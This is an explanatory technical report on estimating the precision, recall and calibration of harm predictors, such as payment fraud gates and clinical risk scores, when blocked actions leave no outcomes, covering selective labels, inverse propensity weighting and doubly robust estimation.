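# Estimating the accuracy of harm predictors when flagged actions are blocked

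## Why can a harm predictor's accuracy not be read from its own logs?

A harm predictor is a model or person that scores a proposed action by how likely it is to cause a defined harm. Payment companies score card payments for fraud, banks score loan applications for default, courts score defendants for the risk that they will offend before trial, and monitoring software can score an AI agent's next step. Usually, a gate then blocks any action whose score is too high.

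Checking a predictor means comparing its forecasts with what happened, but blocking an action prevents the forecast harm from happening. A payment company can look up which of the payments it processed were fraudulent, but not whether a refused payment would have been. Researchers call outcome data ("labels") selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) connect this problem to a medical literature, going back at least to 1983, on "verification bias", which arises because doctors learn for certain who has a disease only among the patients they chose to test.

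### The outcome table

Let X be the features recorded about an action, such as the payment amount and the card's country, and let s(X) be the score the predictor computes from them. The gate flags an action when s(X) exceeds a threshold t. R is 1 if the action went ahead and 0 if the gate blocked it. Y is 1 if allowing the action would cause harm and 0 if it would not.

Under this definition, Y has a value for blocked actions too, but nobody observes it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same target for evaluation: the outcome that would have followed had the case gone ahead. The definition assumes that this outcome does not depend on who let the action through or on what happened to other actions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*,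 write the recorded outcome as a product, R × Y in this report's notation. The product is zero for every blocked action, harmful or not. A zero in the harm column of a log can therefore mean either that the action went ahead and caused no harm or that it was blocked and its outcome was not observed.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's conference talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, uses invented round numbers to explain the problem. A system scores 1,000,000 payments from 0 to 100. It allows the 900,000 that score below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. If the system blocks all of the other 100,000, its log can't show how many of them would have been fraudulent.

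| | Harmful (Y = 1) | Harmless (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked (R = 0) | unknown | unknown | 100,000 |
| Not flagged, allowed (R = 1) | 10,000 | 890,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | unknown | unknown | 1,000,000 |

Most measures of accuracy depend on how many blocked actions would have caused harm, which the log does not record. Call this number H. The log is compatible with any value of H from zero to 100,000. Precision, the share of flagged actions that would have caused harm, is H / 100,000. Recall, the share of all harmful actions that the gate flagged, is H / (H + 10,000). The false positive rate, the share of all harmless actions that the gate flagged, is (100,000 − H) / (990,000 − H).

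| If H were | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 50,000 | 50% | 83.3% | 5.3% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 90.9% | 0% |

The log shows that the gate let 10,000 harmful payments through, so recall cannot exceed 90.9% even if every blocked payment was harmful. It also shows that 1.1% of allowed payments were harmful. An operator still cannot tell from these figures whether the gate mostly blocks thieves or legitimate customers.

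A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the actions it gives a 20% chance of causing harm do cause harm. An operator can check this only for scores below the threshold, because the gate blocks the actions that score above it.

Published error rates need careful reading for the same reason. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's fraud system, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. On those figures, a million payments include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar blocks about 999 legitimate payments. Even if it caught every fraud, roughly half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate, so its precision would be about 50% despite the low false positive rate. A company can know either number only if it has some way to learn what would have happened to the payments it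 blocked.

Computing the metrics on only the 900,000 allowed payments gives meaningless results at the gate's own threshold. None of these payments was flagged, so recall is zero out of 10,000, the false positive rate is zero, and precision is zero divided by zero. Overall accuracy (the share of payments that the gate classified correctly) is 98.9%, whether every blocked payment was fraudulent or none was. Across all million payments, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 89% to 99%.

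Inspecting the blocked rows one at a time doesn't help either. Suppose two payments both score 87, one made by a thief with a stolen card number and the other by a cardholder buying a present while abroad. The gate blocks both, so their log entries show the same decision and no outcome. Complaints supply a few of the missing outcomes. Manapat imagined a business protesting, ten days after a launch, that the gate was blocking its known good customers. But thieves have less reason to complain, and many honest customers pay another way instead, so a count of complaints doesn't give a reliable rate.

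Operators nevertheless fill in the column, often without noticing that they are assuming the outcomes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which researchers count every untested patient as healthy. In the payments example, that convention sets H to zero and makes the predictor appear worthless. A dashboard that counts every block as a fraud prevented sets H to 100,000 and reports perfect precision.

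### How outcomes go missing

How much an analyst can recover from the logs depends on why some outcomes are missing. Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) when, among actions with the same recorded features X, the chance of seeing the outcome Y (R = 1) does not depend on Y itself: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). For example, a bank might randomly let through one in ten flagged payments under $50 and one in a hundred larger ones, and record the amounts. Among flagged payments with the same recorded features, chance alone determines which go through, so the fraud rate among those that went through is a fair estimate of the rate among those that were blocked.

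Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) when that equality fails. Suppose an analyst at the bank phones the customer about each flagged payment, releases the payment if the customer sounds genuine, and records nothing about the call. The payments she releases will be safer than blocked payments with identical records, so an estimate of precision from them will be too low. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats this as the standard difficulty, in which past decisions drew on features that also correlate with the outcome but cannot be adjusted for because they were not recorded. It is impossible to tell from the logs alone which of the two conditions holds, because a test would need the missing outcomes.

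A further condition, positivity, requires every kind of action under study to have a propensity above zero. An action's propensity is the probability that it went ahead, given what the operator recorded at the time. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that if a decision never occurs for some kind of case, the data contain no information about what it would lead to. For example, if a gate blocks every payment scoring above 50, a payment scoring 80 has a propensity of zero.

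MAR can hold even when positivity fails, as it does with a fully automatic gate. Such a gate decides by the recorded features alone, so MAR holds perfectly, but it blocks every flagged action, so positivity fails for all of them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, make the general point that standard corrections for selection bias often cannot deal with selective labels even when there are no unrecorded factors. If the gate blocks every action scoring above 50, an analyst can still fit a curve to the harm rates at scores from 0 to 50 and extend it to 100. The extension then depends on the assumed shape of the curve, with no observations above 50 to check it.

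More data of the same kind do not help either. Ten million payments through the same gate would increase the counts in the table but leave the same two cells empty. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states that a model's average loss, and comparisons of error that condition on the true outcome, are "not identified" without further assumptions, meaning that even an unlimited sample would not determine them.

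When some outcomes of every kind are visible, which measures go wrong depends on the pattern of missing outcomes. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases with a predictor that knew the true probabilities, then hid outcomes in different ways. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The table gives the estimates an analyst would get from the visible outcomes alone.

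| Which outcomes are visible | AUROC | Precision | Calibration appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.84 | 0.75 | correct |
| Mostly cases hard to predict (MAR) | 0.68 | 0.63 | correct |
| Mostly cases easy to predict (MAR) | 0.91 | 0.85 | correct |
| Positive cases half as often as negative (MNAR) | 0.84 | 0.61 | too pessimistic |
| Negative cases half as often as positive (MNAR) | 0.84 | 0.86 | too optimistic |

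Under MAR, the outcome is equally frequent among visible and hidden cases with the same score, so calibration is unaffected, but AUROC changes with the mix of easy and hard cases. In the MNAR rows, AUROC is unaffected because Corbin and colleagues removed positive or negative cases at a flat rate, regardless of score. Human decision-makers are unlikely to hide cases so evenly, and when both hidden information and recorded features drive their decisions, AUROC measured on the visible cases can be badly wrong.

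Schubert and colleagues found such a failure in emergency medicine. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms (ECGs) which patients would need a stent or bypass surgery, which doctors establish only after threading a catheter to the heart. AUROC ranged from 0.740 to 0.770 among patients who had the catheter procedure, but from 0.381 to 0.478 among those who had neither that procedure nor a stress test. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients the models rated as safer tended to fare worse.

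In an invented example, 1,000 patients have ECGs that look normal, but 100 of them have a heart condition that does not appear on an ECG. Doctors test 80 of those 100 because they are in severe pain, and also test 45 of the other 900. Of the 125 tested patients, 80 (64%) are ill, compared with 20 of the 875 untested patients (about 2%). A model trained only on tested patients' ECGs will learn that a normal ECG signals danger. The outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) because the patients' pain, which was not recorded, influenced who was tested.

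The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. Untested patients have no catheter result, so the team scored the models on major cardiac events within 30 days, which can happen for other reasons. This substitute is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because models that the team trained on kinds of heart attack clearly visible on an ECG, using a separate set of patients from Chongqing, kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709.

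### Retraining on what the gate let through

The missing outcomes also make the next predictor worse. Manapat describes a team, using illustrative dates, that trained a fraud model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and validated it on October's payments. The team liked the result and began to block every payment that scored above 50. A year later, it trained a new model on data from twelve months later, with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The new model did much worse in validation and also performed badly in production.

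Manapat attributed the decline to the first model's blocking. He agreed that fraudsters adapt, which is the usual explanation, but did not think adaptation could account for so dramatic a change. For a year, the first model had blocked payments scoring above 50, so those payments had produced no outcomes. They presumably included the most obvious frauds. The fraud left to learn from was mostly fraud that the first model had missed. Manapat gave no figures for the decline and no test to distinguish his explanation from adaptation, so the diagnosis rests on how plausible the mechanism is.

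That mechanism contains two faults. Losing the easy fraud from the training set produces a worse model, and losing it from the validation set makes even an unchanged model look worse. Corbin and colleagues isolated the validation fault. They built models to predict the results of three common laboratory tests from Stanford hospital records, then simulated an alert advising doctors not to order a test whose result was already predictable. When the alert succeeds, the test is not done, so the data lack the results the model was most confident about. With the models held fixed, AUROC on the remaining tests fell as much as 20% below its true value, a drop that might well lead a hospital to discard a working tool.

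*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the error from the fault in training can span the whole range of possible models. In its example, 90% of people have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and everyone has a positive label, like loan applicants who would all repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and B. It gives each person the score θx and accepts scores of zero or more. Training on everyone would set θ to 0, the best compromise for a model that cannot score both groups highly. Once a lender deploys any θ above 0, it accepts only the x = 1 group, and retraining on that group moves θ to B, the far end of the range, even though the population has not changed. The model is artificially crude, since adding a constant term would let it fit both groups. The proof therefore shows what can happen, but not how far a real fraud model would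 drift.

Even the outcomes of allowed payments can arrive late. A cardholder can take "a week or two weeks or two months", in Manapat's words, to notice a fraudulent charge and dispute it. His team therefore left a buffer of about 60 days between the last payment in its data and the day of training. In the running example, the 10,000 harmful payments among those allowed are the count after the disputes have come in. An analyst who checked the log after a week would find fewer, and would underestimate how many harmful payments the gate had missed. Waiting fixes this problem but makes the data older. It doesn't help with blocked payments, because they never appear on a card statement.

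### Accuracy, prevention and the choice of threshold

Someone who asks whether a gate works may be asking how accurate the predictor is, how much harm the gate prevents, or whether a different threshold would do better. Each question needs different evidence. Accuracy is only how well the scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones, and we can't measure it from the outcome table because the row for blocked actions is empty.

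The harm a gate prevents also depends on what people do after a block. Manapat mentioned that a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row, and one who gives up on one shop may go to another. If H were 50,000 and a fifth of those frauds succeeded elsewhere, the gate would have prevented 40,000 frauds, but its precision would still be 50%. Liu and colleagues treat prevention as a causal effect, the difference between outcomes with and without an intervention, and warn that accurate predictions do not guarantee such an effect. One of their examples is Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts, which an observational study suggested had little or no effect on how students fared. That system directed help to people and blocked nothing, but a gate can also predict accurately without improving outcomes.

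Choosing a threshold means weighing two kinds of error, and D'Amour observes that these can hurt different parties: a bad loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. The log is also one-sided, because it records repayment only for loans that were made. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a microlending company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The repayment records showed whether the AI was right to refuse loans the officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve loans they had refused.

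The payment gate's operator can likewise judge a move from 50 down to 40 by counting the fraudulent and honest payments that scored between 40 and 50, since all of them went through. If 3,000 of 20,000 such payments proved fraudulent, the lower threshold would have stopped those 3,000 and blocked 17,000 honest payments. Customers who complain about needless blocks want the threshold raised, say to 70. The operator can't judge that change from the logs, because the gate blocked every payment that scored between 50 and 70, so the logs don't show which of them were fraudulent.

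## How does inverse propensity weighting estimate accuracy from randomly released actions?

An operator can fill in the empty row of the outcome table by letting a few flagged actions through at random. Manapat applied this to the payments example. The gate still flags the 100,000 payments that score above 50, but now releases each with 5% probability, so about 5,000 go through. In his invented figures, 4,000 of these are fraudulent and 1,000 are legitimate.

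The released payments are chosen at random, so they are a fair sample of everything the gate flagged. Each one represents 20 flagged payments, itself and 19 that the gate blocked. The 4,000 observed frauds therefore represent about 80,000 frauds among the flagged payments, which is an estimate of H, the number missing from the log. Precision is 80,000 / 100,000, or 80%. Adding the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 gives a total of 90,000, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. The false positive rate is 20,000 / 910,000, or 2.2%.

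Manapat counted all 80,000 flagged frauds as caught by the model, so the 89% describes the predictor. The gate released 4,000 of those frauds, so it stopped 76,000 of the 90,000, or 84%. The gap of about four points comes from releasing flagged transactions to measure the predictor's accuracy.

### Why weighting works

An operator need not release every flagged action with the same probability. Let e(X) be an action's propensity. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) counts each observed outcome 1/e(X) times. A payment that had a 5% chance of release counts 20 times, and a payment that the gate was certain to allow counts once. Blocked actions have R = 0 and drop out. The average of the weighted outcomes equals the true rate of harm:

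E[RY / e(X)] = E[ E[R | X] × E[Y | X] / e(X) ]

= E[ E[Y | X] ] = E[Y]

The first line averages over actions with the same features X and then splits the product RY into two factors, which is valid if outcomes are missing at random (MAR). In the second line, E[R | X] equals e(X), so it cancels. The cancellation requires the true propensity, and the division requires positivity, meaning that e(X) is never zero. A gate that decides by drawing a random number satisfies MAR by design, since the draw is independent of what the action would have done.

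The derivation leads to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, (1/n) Σ RY/e(X), which averages over all n actions in the log. The self-normalized or Hájek estimator divides by the total weight rather than n: Σ RY/e(X) divided by Σ R/e(X). The two differ when, by chance, the gate releases more or fewer actions than planned. Suppose it releases 5,100 of 100,000 flagged payments, and 4,080 of them, still 80%, are fraudulent. Horvitz–Thompson multiplies 4,080 by 20 to get 81,600 frauds, then divides by 100,000 to get a precision of 81.6%. Hájek divides the same 81,600 by the total weight of 102,000 and gets 80%. The Hájek estimator is slightly biased in small samples but usually varies less.

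For the payments already in the log, the only sampling error comes from which flagged payments the gate happened to release. The standard error of H is about 1,230 frauds with Horvitz–Thompson and about 550 with Hájek. For precision under Hájek, the squared standard error is

Σ w(w − 1)(Y − P)² / (Σ w)²

where w is the weight 1/e(X), P is the estimated precision, and the sums run over flagged payments that went through. An action that was certain to go ahead has w = 1 and adds no error. In Manapat's example, the standard error is 0.0055, so a 95% interval for precision runs from 78.9% to 81.1%. The interval for recall is narrower still, from 88.8% to 89.0%, because recall hardly changes with H once H is much larger than the number of missed frauds.

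Rare harm is harder to measure. If only 50 of the 5,000 released payments had been fraudulent, H would be about 1,000, give or take 270, and recall could be between 6.8% and 11.3%.

### Weighted accuracy measures

The same weights can be used to estimate any measure built from counts of actions, so that the estimate covers the blocked ones. In the table, w is the weight R/e(X), which is zero for a blocked action. F is 1 if the predictor flags the action, p is the probability of harm it assigns, and B is 1 if the score falls in the band under study.

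| Measure | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|
| Precision | Σ wFY / Σ wF |
| Recall | Σ wFY / Σ wY |
| False positive rate | Σ wF(1 − Y) / Σ w(1 − Y) |
| Brier score | Σ w(Y − p)² / Σ w |
| Harm rate within a score band | Σ wBY / Σ wB |
| AUROC | weight of harmful–harmless pairs in the right order / weight of all such pairs |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The harm rate within a band of forecasts shows whether the predictor is calibrated there.

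AUROC compares pairs of actions, so each harmful–harmless pair gets the product of its two weights. A released payment with weight 5 and another with weight 4 form a pair that counts 20 times, because the gate had a 1-in-20 chance of releasing both. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) proves that this weighting identifies the AUROC for the whole population, provided that harmful–harmless pairs have some chance of appearing in the data. This result, like the paper's results for squared error and calibration, holds even if the predictor is badly wrong.

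### Working with unequal weights

Manapat's team replaced the flat 5% release probability with one that falls as the score rises, so more releases come from payments the model was unsure about. The estimator needs only a record of these probabilities. For every payment, the team logged the score, the release probability, the gate's original decision and its action after the random draw.

Manapat illustrated the calculation with a small log. One payment scored 55 and had a 30% chance of release but was not selected, so its outcome is unknown and the calculation excludes it, leaving four payments. The totals he gave imply the weight and the range of scores in the third row.

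| Score | Propensity | Weight | Fraudulent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | no |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | yes |

At the gate's threshold of 50, flagged payments have a total weight of 9, and fraudulent payments account for 5 of that, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. All fraudulent payments have a total weight of 6, and those that scored above 50 account for 5 of that, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. The weighted AUROC is 26/30, or 0.87, because the only pair in the wrong order is the fraudulent payment that scored 45 and the legitimate payment with weight 4.

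The same four rows also give estimates for thresholds that the gate has never used. Blocking everything above 40 would give a precision of 6/10 and a recall of 100%, while blocking only above 62 would give a precision of 100% and leave recall at 5/6. The estimates for 62 would be impossible to compute from a log without releases.

An analyst can also use one weighted log to compare any number of new predictors after the fact. Manapat contrasted this with an A/B test, which splits live traffic between the current model and a challenger. However, an analyst who tries hundreds of predictors on the same few released payments will tend to pick one that fits those payments by luck.

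His team also applied these weights to released payments when training new models. Senthil Nathan warns in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, an account of the same fraud system, that new models would otherwise "forget" how to detect the fraud that Stripe blocks.

### Effective sample size and very large weights

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², which is the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same standard error. Manapat's four rows have a total weight of 11, and their squared weights add up to 43, so the effective sample size is 121/43, or 2.8. Precision depends only on the two flagged rows, which have an effective sample size of 2.0, and the standard error of the 56% estimate is about 31 percentage points. Manapat meant the table only to show the arithmetic.

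In the flat 5% example, the 5,000 released payments all have weight 20, so their effective sample size is the full 5,000. The effective sample size of the whole log of 905,000 observed payments is about 345,000. The smaller figure is the relevant one for precision, because payments below the threshold carry no information about how many flagged payments were fraudulent. Reporting only the larger figure would make the evidence about the gate look much stronger than it is.

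Very large weights sometimes made Stripe's estimates of precision and recall jump dramatically. Manapat's team tracked both over a rolling 90-day window. The release curve was so steep that perhaps one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100 went through. Each one had a weight of 10,000, so the estimates moved whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Suppose a window contains 1,000 released payments with a weight of 20 each, 80% of them fraudulent, and then one payment with a weight of 10,000 arrives. That payment holds a third of the total weight and reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 9. Estimated precision rises from 80% to 87% if the payment is fraudulent or drops to 53% if it isn't, then returns to 80% when the payment leaves the window.

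Analysts often respond by clipping, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 200, the effective sample size in this example rises to 927, and estimated precision stays between 79% and 80% whether or not the last payment is fraudulent. However, clipping biases the estimate. A payment that ought to count 10,000 times now counts 200 times, so the highest-scoring payments have little effect on the estimate. If nearly all of them are fraudulent, clipping makes the predictor look worse than it is. An analyst should choose the cap before seeing the outcomes, or show how the results change with different caps.

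### Bootstrap intervals and independence

Manapat suggested bootstrapping to obtain error bars. The analyst draws rows from the log at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recomputes precision and recall. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimates are. This also works for measures such as AUROC, whose error bars have no convenient formula. However, bootstrapping can only draw rows that are already in the log. If no payment with a release probability of 1 in 10,000 has gone through, no resample will include one, and the error bars will be too narrow.

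Bootstrapping also assumes that the rows are independent, but a fraudster's ten attempts with one failing card, for example, are one event. Manapat's solution was to make a single random draw for each checkout session and allow or block every attempt in it. An analyst should then resample whole sessions, because resampling single payments would treat those ten attempts as independent evidence.

Repeated attempts can also make the outcome of one case depend on whether the gate blocked another. *Active & Passive Causal Inference* (Im and Cho, 2023) lists four basic assumptions for estimating an action's effect from data. In the terms used here, they are MAR, positivity, a recorded outcome that matches the one the action would cause, and no interference between cases. The paper presents random assignment as a way to satisfy all four, but in payments it does not guarantee the last. If the gate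 blocks a thief's first attempt and releases the second, the second fraud happened partly because of the block. Making one random draw per session removes much of this interference, though a thief can still start a new session with another card.

### Checking the weights

An operator can test the propensities before looking at any outcomes. Setting Y to 1 in the derivation shows that R/e(X) has an expected value of exactly 1 if the propensities are correct. With 100,000 flagged payments and a 5% release rate, the observed average should fall between about 0.97 and 1.03. If the propensities leave out a later rule that blocks half the released payments, the average will be close to 0.5. If the gate never releases the 10,000 highest-scoring payments, the average will be close to 0.9, because a tenth of the flagged payments cannot be represented. Repeating the check for each score band and each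 week can reveal errors in opposite directions that cancel in the overall average.

Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used this check on 103 million Criteo advertisements in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*. The system filled each banner by drawing products at random, with known probabilities that favoured some products over others. The team then used the log to evaluate other rules for choosing products, including one that picked every product with equal probability. Each advertisement's weight is its probability under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one, and the weights should still average 1.

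For banners with two products, the average weight under the equal-probability rule was 0.931, with a 99% interval from 0.883 to 0.979. The interval excludes the true value of 1, even though Criteo recorded the probabilities accurately. Some banners had a tiny chance of appearing, about 1 in 340 million for the least likely one in the log, so they carry very large weights under the equal-probability rule. Most such banners never appeared in the log, and the average was too low without them. The usual formula for the interval works only when the sample is large enough for its average to follow a bell curve, and even tens of millions of rows were not enough. Lefortier and colleagues caution against relying on a single estimate in such cases, and they compared learning methods only on banners with one product.

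The estimates are worst for banners with several products, because each banner's propensity comes from multiplying one probability per position. The same problem arises when an AI agent takes many steps in a row.

### Adding a model of the outcome

Weighting uses the features of a blocked action only to decide how much a similar released action should count. A doubly robust estimator also uses them to predict the missing outcome. Let m(X) be any estimate of the probability of harm given the recorded features. The estimator averages

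m(X) + R(Y − m(X)) / e(X)

over all actions. The first term is a prediction for every action, blocked or not. The second takes the errors of those predictions among released actions and weights them up to correct the total.

Suppose an overconfident model puts the chance of fraud at 90% for all 100,000 flagged payments. Its predictions add up to 90,000 frauds. Among the 5,000 released payments, it predicts 4,500 frauds but only 4,000 occur, an excess of 500. Multiplying that excess by 20 gives a correction of 10,000, which lowers the estimate to 80,000. In the unlucky draw with 5,100 releases and 4,080 frauds, the doubly robust estimate is 79,800. This is much closer to 80,000 than the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of 81,600, even though the model's predictions are ten percentage points too high.

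The name comes from the estimator's behaviour when one of its two ingredients is wrong. For actions with given features, its bias is

(true propensity / assumed propensity − 1) × (true harm rate − m(X))

The bias is zero if either factor is zero, and small if both are small. For example, if the true propensity is 10% higher than the assumed one and the harm model is ten points too low, the estimate is off by one point.

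When the gate has logged its own release probabilities, the first factor is zero, so the outcome model only reduces noise. Suppose m(X) divides the flagged payments into 75,000 with a 98% chance of fraud and 25,000 with a 26% chance. The standard error of H falls to about 345 frauds, compared with 550 for Hájek and 1,230 for Horvitz–Thompson. Such a model helps most when the gate can release only a few payments.

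Double robustness matters more when someone has to estimate the propensities. Boyer and colleagues tested this in simulated patients, about 55% of whom started a treatment that lowered their risk. They estimated how accurately a model would predict outcomes if nobody took the treatment, so the treated patients correspond to blocked actions. They deliberately left necessary terms out of the propensity model, the outcome model or neither. The table gives the average Brier score estimate over 10,000 simulations; the true value was 0.211.

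| Estimator | Both models correct | Propensity model wrong | Outcome model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Weighting alone | 0.212 | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Doubly robust | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 |

Comparing predictions with the recorded outcomes without correction gave 0.207. The doubly robust estimate stayed close to the truth as long as at least one model was correct, but Boyer and colleagues report that it was biased when both were wrong. Weighting alone usually had the largest standard errors and the outcome model alone the smallest.

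The predictor under test can serve as m(X), since it already estimates the chance of harm. This is safe with logged propensities, provided the predictor wasn't trained on the released actions now used to judge it. It is risky with estimated propensities, because any error in the weights makes the estimate depend partly on the predictor's own forecasts. If the gate releases no flagged actions, there are no prediction errors to weight, and the estimate relies on m(X) to extrapolate from allowed actions to blocked ones with no data to check it.

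### Why logged propensities are better than estimated ones

A gate that draws a random number to decide whether to release an action can record the exact propensity at that moment. Reconstructing it later requires knowing which threshold, release curve and software version were in force, and whether a person intervened. If there was no random draw, the analyst has to estimate propensities by fitting a model of past decisions, and the weights are right only if the model includes everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Reject inference deals with this situation for lenders who approve no one at random.

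Any later removal of entries from the log also needs to be recorded. To save space, Criteo kept only one in ten of the advertisements that nobody clicked, so Lefortier and colleagues had to multiply the weight of each of those by 10.

Estimating the propensity from the data is safe in one case, when every payment had the same random chance of release. If the gate released 5,100 of 100,000 payments under a planned rate of 5%, an analyst can use the actual share, 5.1%, as the propensity. The estimate of H is then 4,080 / 0.051, or 80,000, which matches the Hájek estimate. An analyst who instead groups actions by their features has no such guarantee, because the decisions within each group may not have been as good as random.

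We can rarely measure how far such hopes fall short, because we don't observe the hidden outcomes. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) studied a case where all the outcomes could be observed. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether the written steps actually lead to the answer. Pan and Pan gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, then changed an intermediate value in each and checked whether the model reached the correct new answer. It did so on 50.7% of the problems. Some evaluations of reasoning count only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. On those 515 problems, the model passed the test 58.1% of the time, which is 7.4 percentage points higher.

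Pan and Pan then asked whether weighting could recover the 50.7% from the 515 problems alone. They estimated each problem's chance of a correct original answer from how many of its operations they could have changed. Modeling that chance with a logistic curve lowered the weighted estimate to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. Using the observed rate for each number of operations instead lowered it to 55.5% and removed 34%.

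The weights looked reasonable. The largest was 3.83, and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. The average weight among the 515 problems was 1.95, so the weights sum to about 1,004 for 1,000 problems, and the logistic weights also pass the check described above. That check can detect wrong arithmetic and impossible releases, but not the absence of an important feature. Weights that use each group's observed release rate as the propensity pass it automatically.

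The remaining gap arose because problems with the same number of operations still differed. Among problems with seven operations, the model passed the test on 40.5% of those it had originally answered correctly and on 32.0% overall. The outcomes were therefore missing not at random (MNAR) given the number of operations, the only feature in the weighting model. A richer set of features might have removed more of the gap, and the size of the failure here is weak evidence about its size in payments or lending. But the example shows that estimated weights can be stable and pass their diagnostics while leaving most of the bias in place.

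### When treatment changes the outcome

Medicine and social services face a related problem, but they record an outcome even after intervening. A doctor who sees a high risk of heart disease may prescribe a drug that prevents it. The patient's record then shows the outcome with treatment, whereas the risk score was meant to predict the outcome without it.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in child welfare. Hotline staff in the United States decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and some agencies have been developing risk scores to help them. The outcome in the study was whether someone reported the child again within six months. An investigation can make another report less likely, so a score that correctly identified a child at high risk looks like a false alarm if the investigation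 worked.

Coston and colleagues define precision, recall, the false positive rate and calibration in terms of Y⁰, the outcome that would follow if nobody investigated. In this report's notation, a call that staff did not investigate has R = 1, and its recorded outcome is Y⁰. An investigated call has R = 0, and its recorded outcome may differ from Y⁰ because the investigation could have changed it. Blocking a payment is the special case of a treatment that always prevents the harm, so a gate's log has a zero for every blocked action.

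Using only the calls that staff did not investigate can also give a misleading estimate of accuracy. Staff are more likely to investigate families with a history of abuse, and those families also have longer records, which may make their risk easier to predict. A score could therefore do worse on uninvestigated calls than on all calls. Weighting corrects for this difference if the records contain the factors that influenced staff decisions. Coston and colleagues favour doubly robust estimation because weighting alone is biased when the model of past decisions is wrong.

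The weights can use different features from the predictor. Boyer and colleagues allow a risk score to use a handful of measurements that any clinic can make, while the weights use a much longer list of reasons why patients started treatment. If an analyst builds the weights only from the score's inputs, the weights won't correct for any other reason for treating a patient.

They applied this to statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, using data from 4,149 participants in an American study of heart disease. Two models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease. The ordinary model ignored who had started statins, while the weighted model was fitted with weights to predict risk without statins. On the recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had a slightly lower squared error, 0.069 against 0.072. After correction, the weighted model did better on all three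 estimators, and the ordinary model tended to underestimate the risk people would have faced without the drugs.

The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. The ordinary model's squared error was estimated at 0.086 with an outcome model, 0.109 with weighting and 0.090 with the doubly robust estimator. Boyer and colleagues point out that the three estimates should differ only by chance if the models behind them are right, so the differences suggest that at least one model was wrong. An operator with estimated propensities can make the same comparison and treat disagreement as a sign that a model may be wrong. The effect on AUROC is also unclear, because the paper's text reports a fall of 3–10% after correction, while its results table shows a rise from 0.710 to between 0.719 and 0.753 for the ordinary model.

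Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend the weighted measures to cases where treatment can begin at any time during follow-up. To test predictions of what happens without treatment, they follow each patient until treatment starts and discard later data. Patients who remain untreated then receive larger weights to represent similar patients who have started treatment. The weight at any moment is the inverse of the probability of having stayed untreated until then, recalculated from the patient's health at each visit. The method gives weighted versions of calibration, the Brier score and the c-index, which resembles AUROC but measures how often the patient who suffered the event sooner had the higher predicted risk.

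In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the weighted measures matched the true values when the assumptions held. Comparing predictions with outcomes only among patients who stayed untreated, without weighting, made a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated and exaggerated how well it ranked patients. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately violated the assumptions, the weighted estimates became biased, but they were still closer to the truth than the unweighted estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons.

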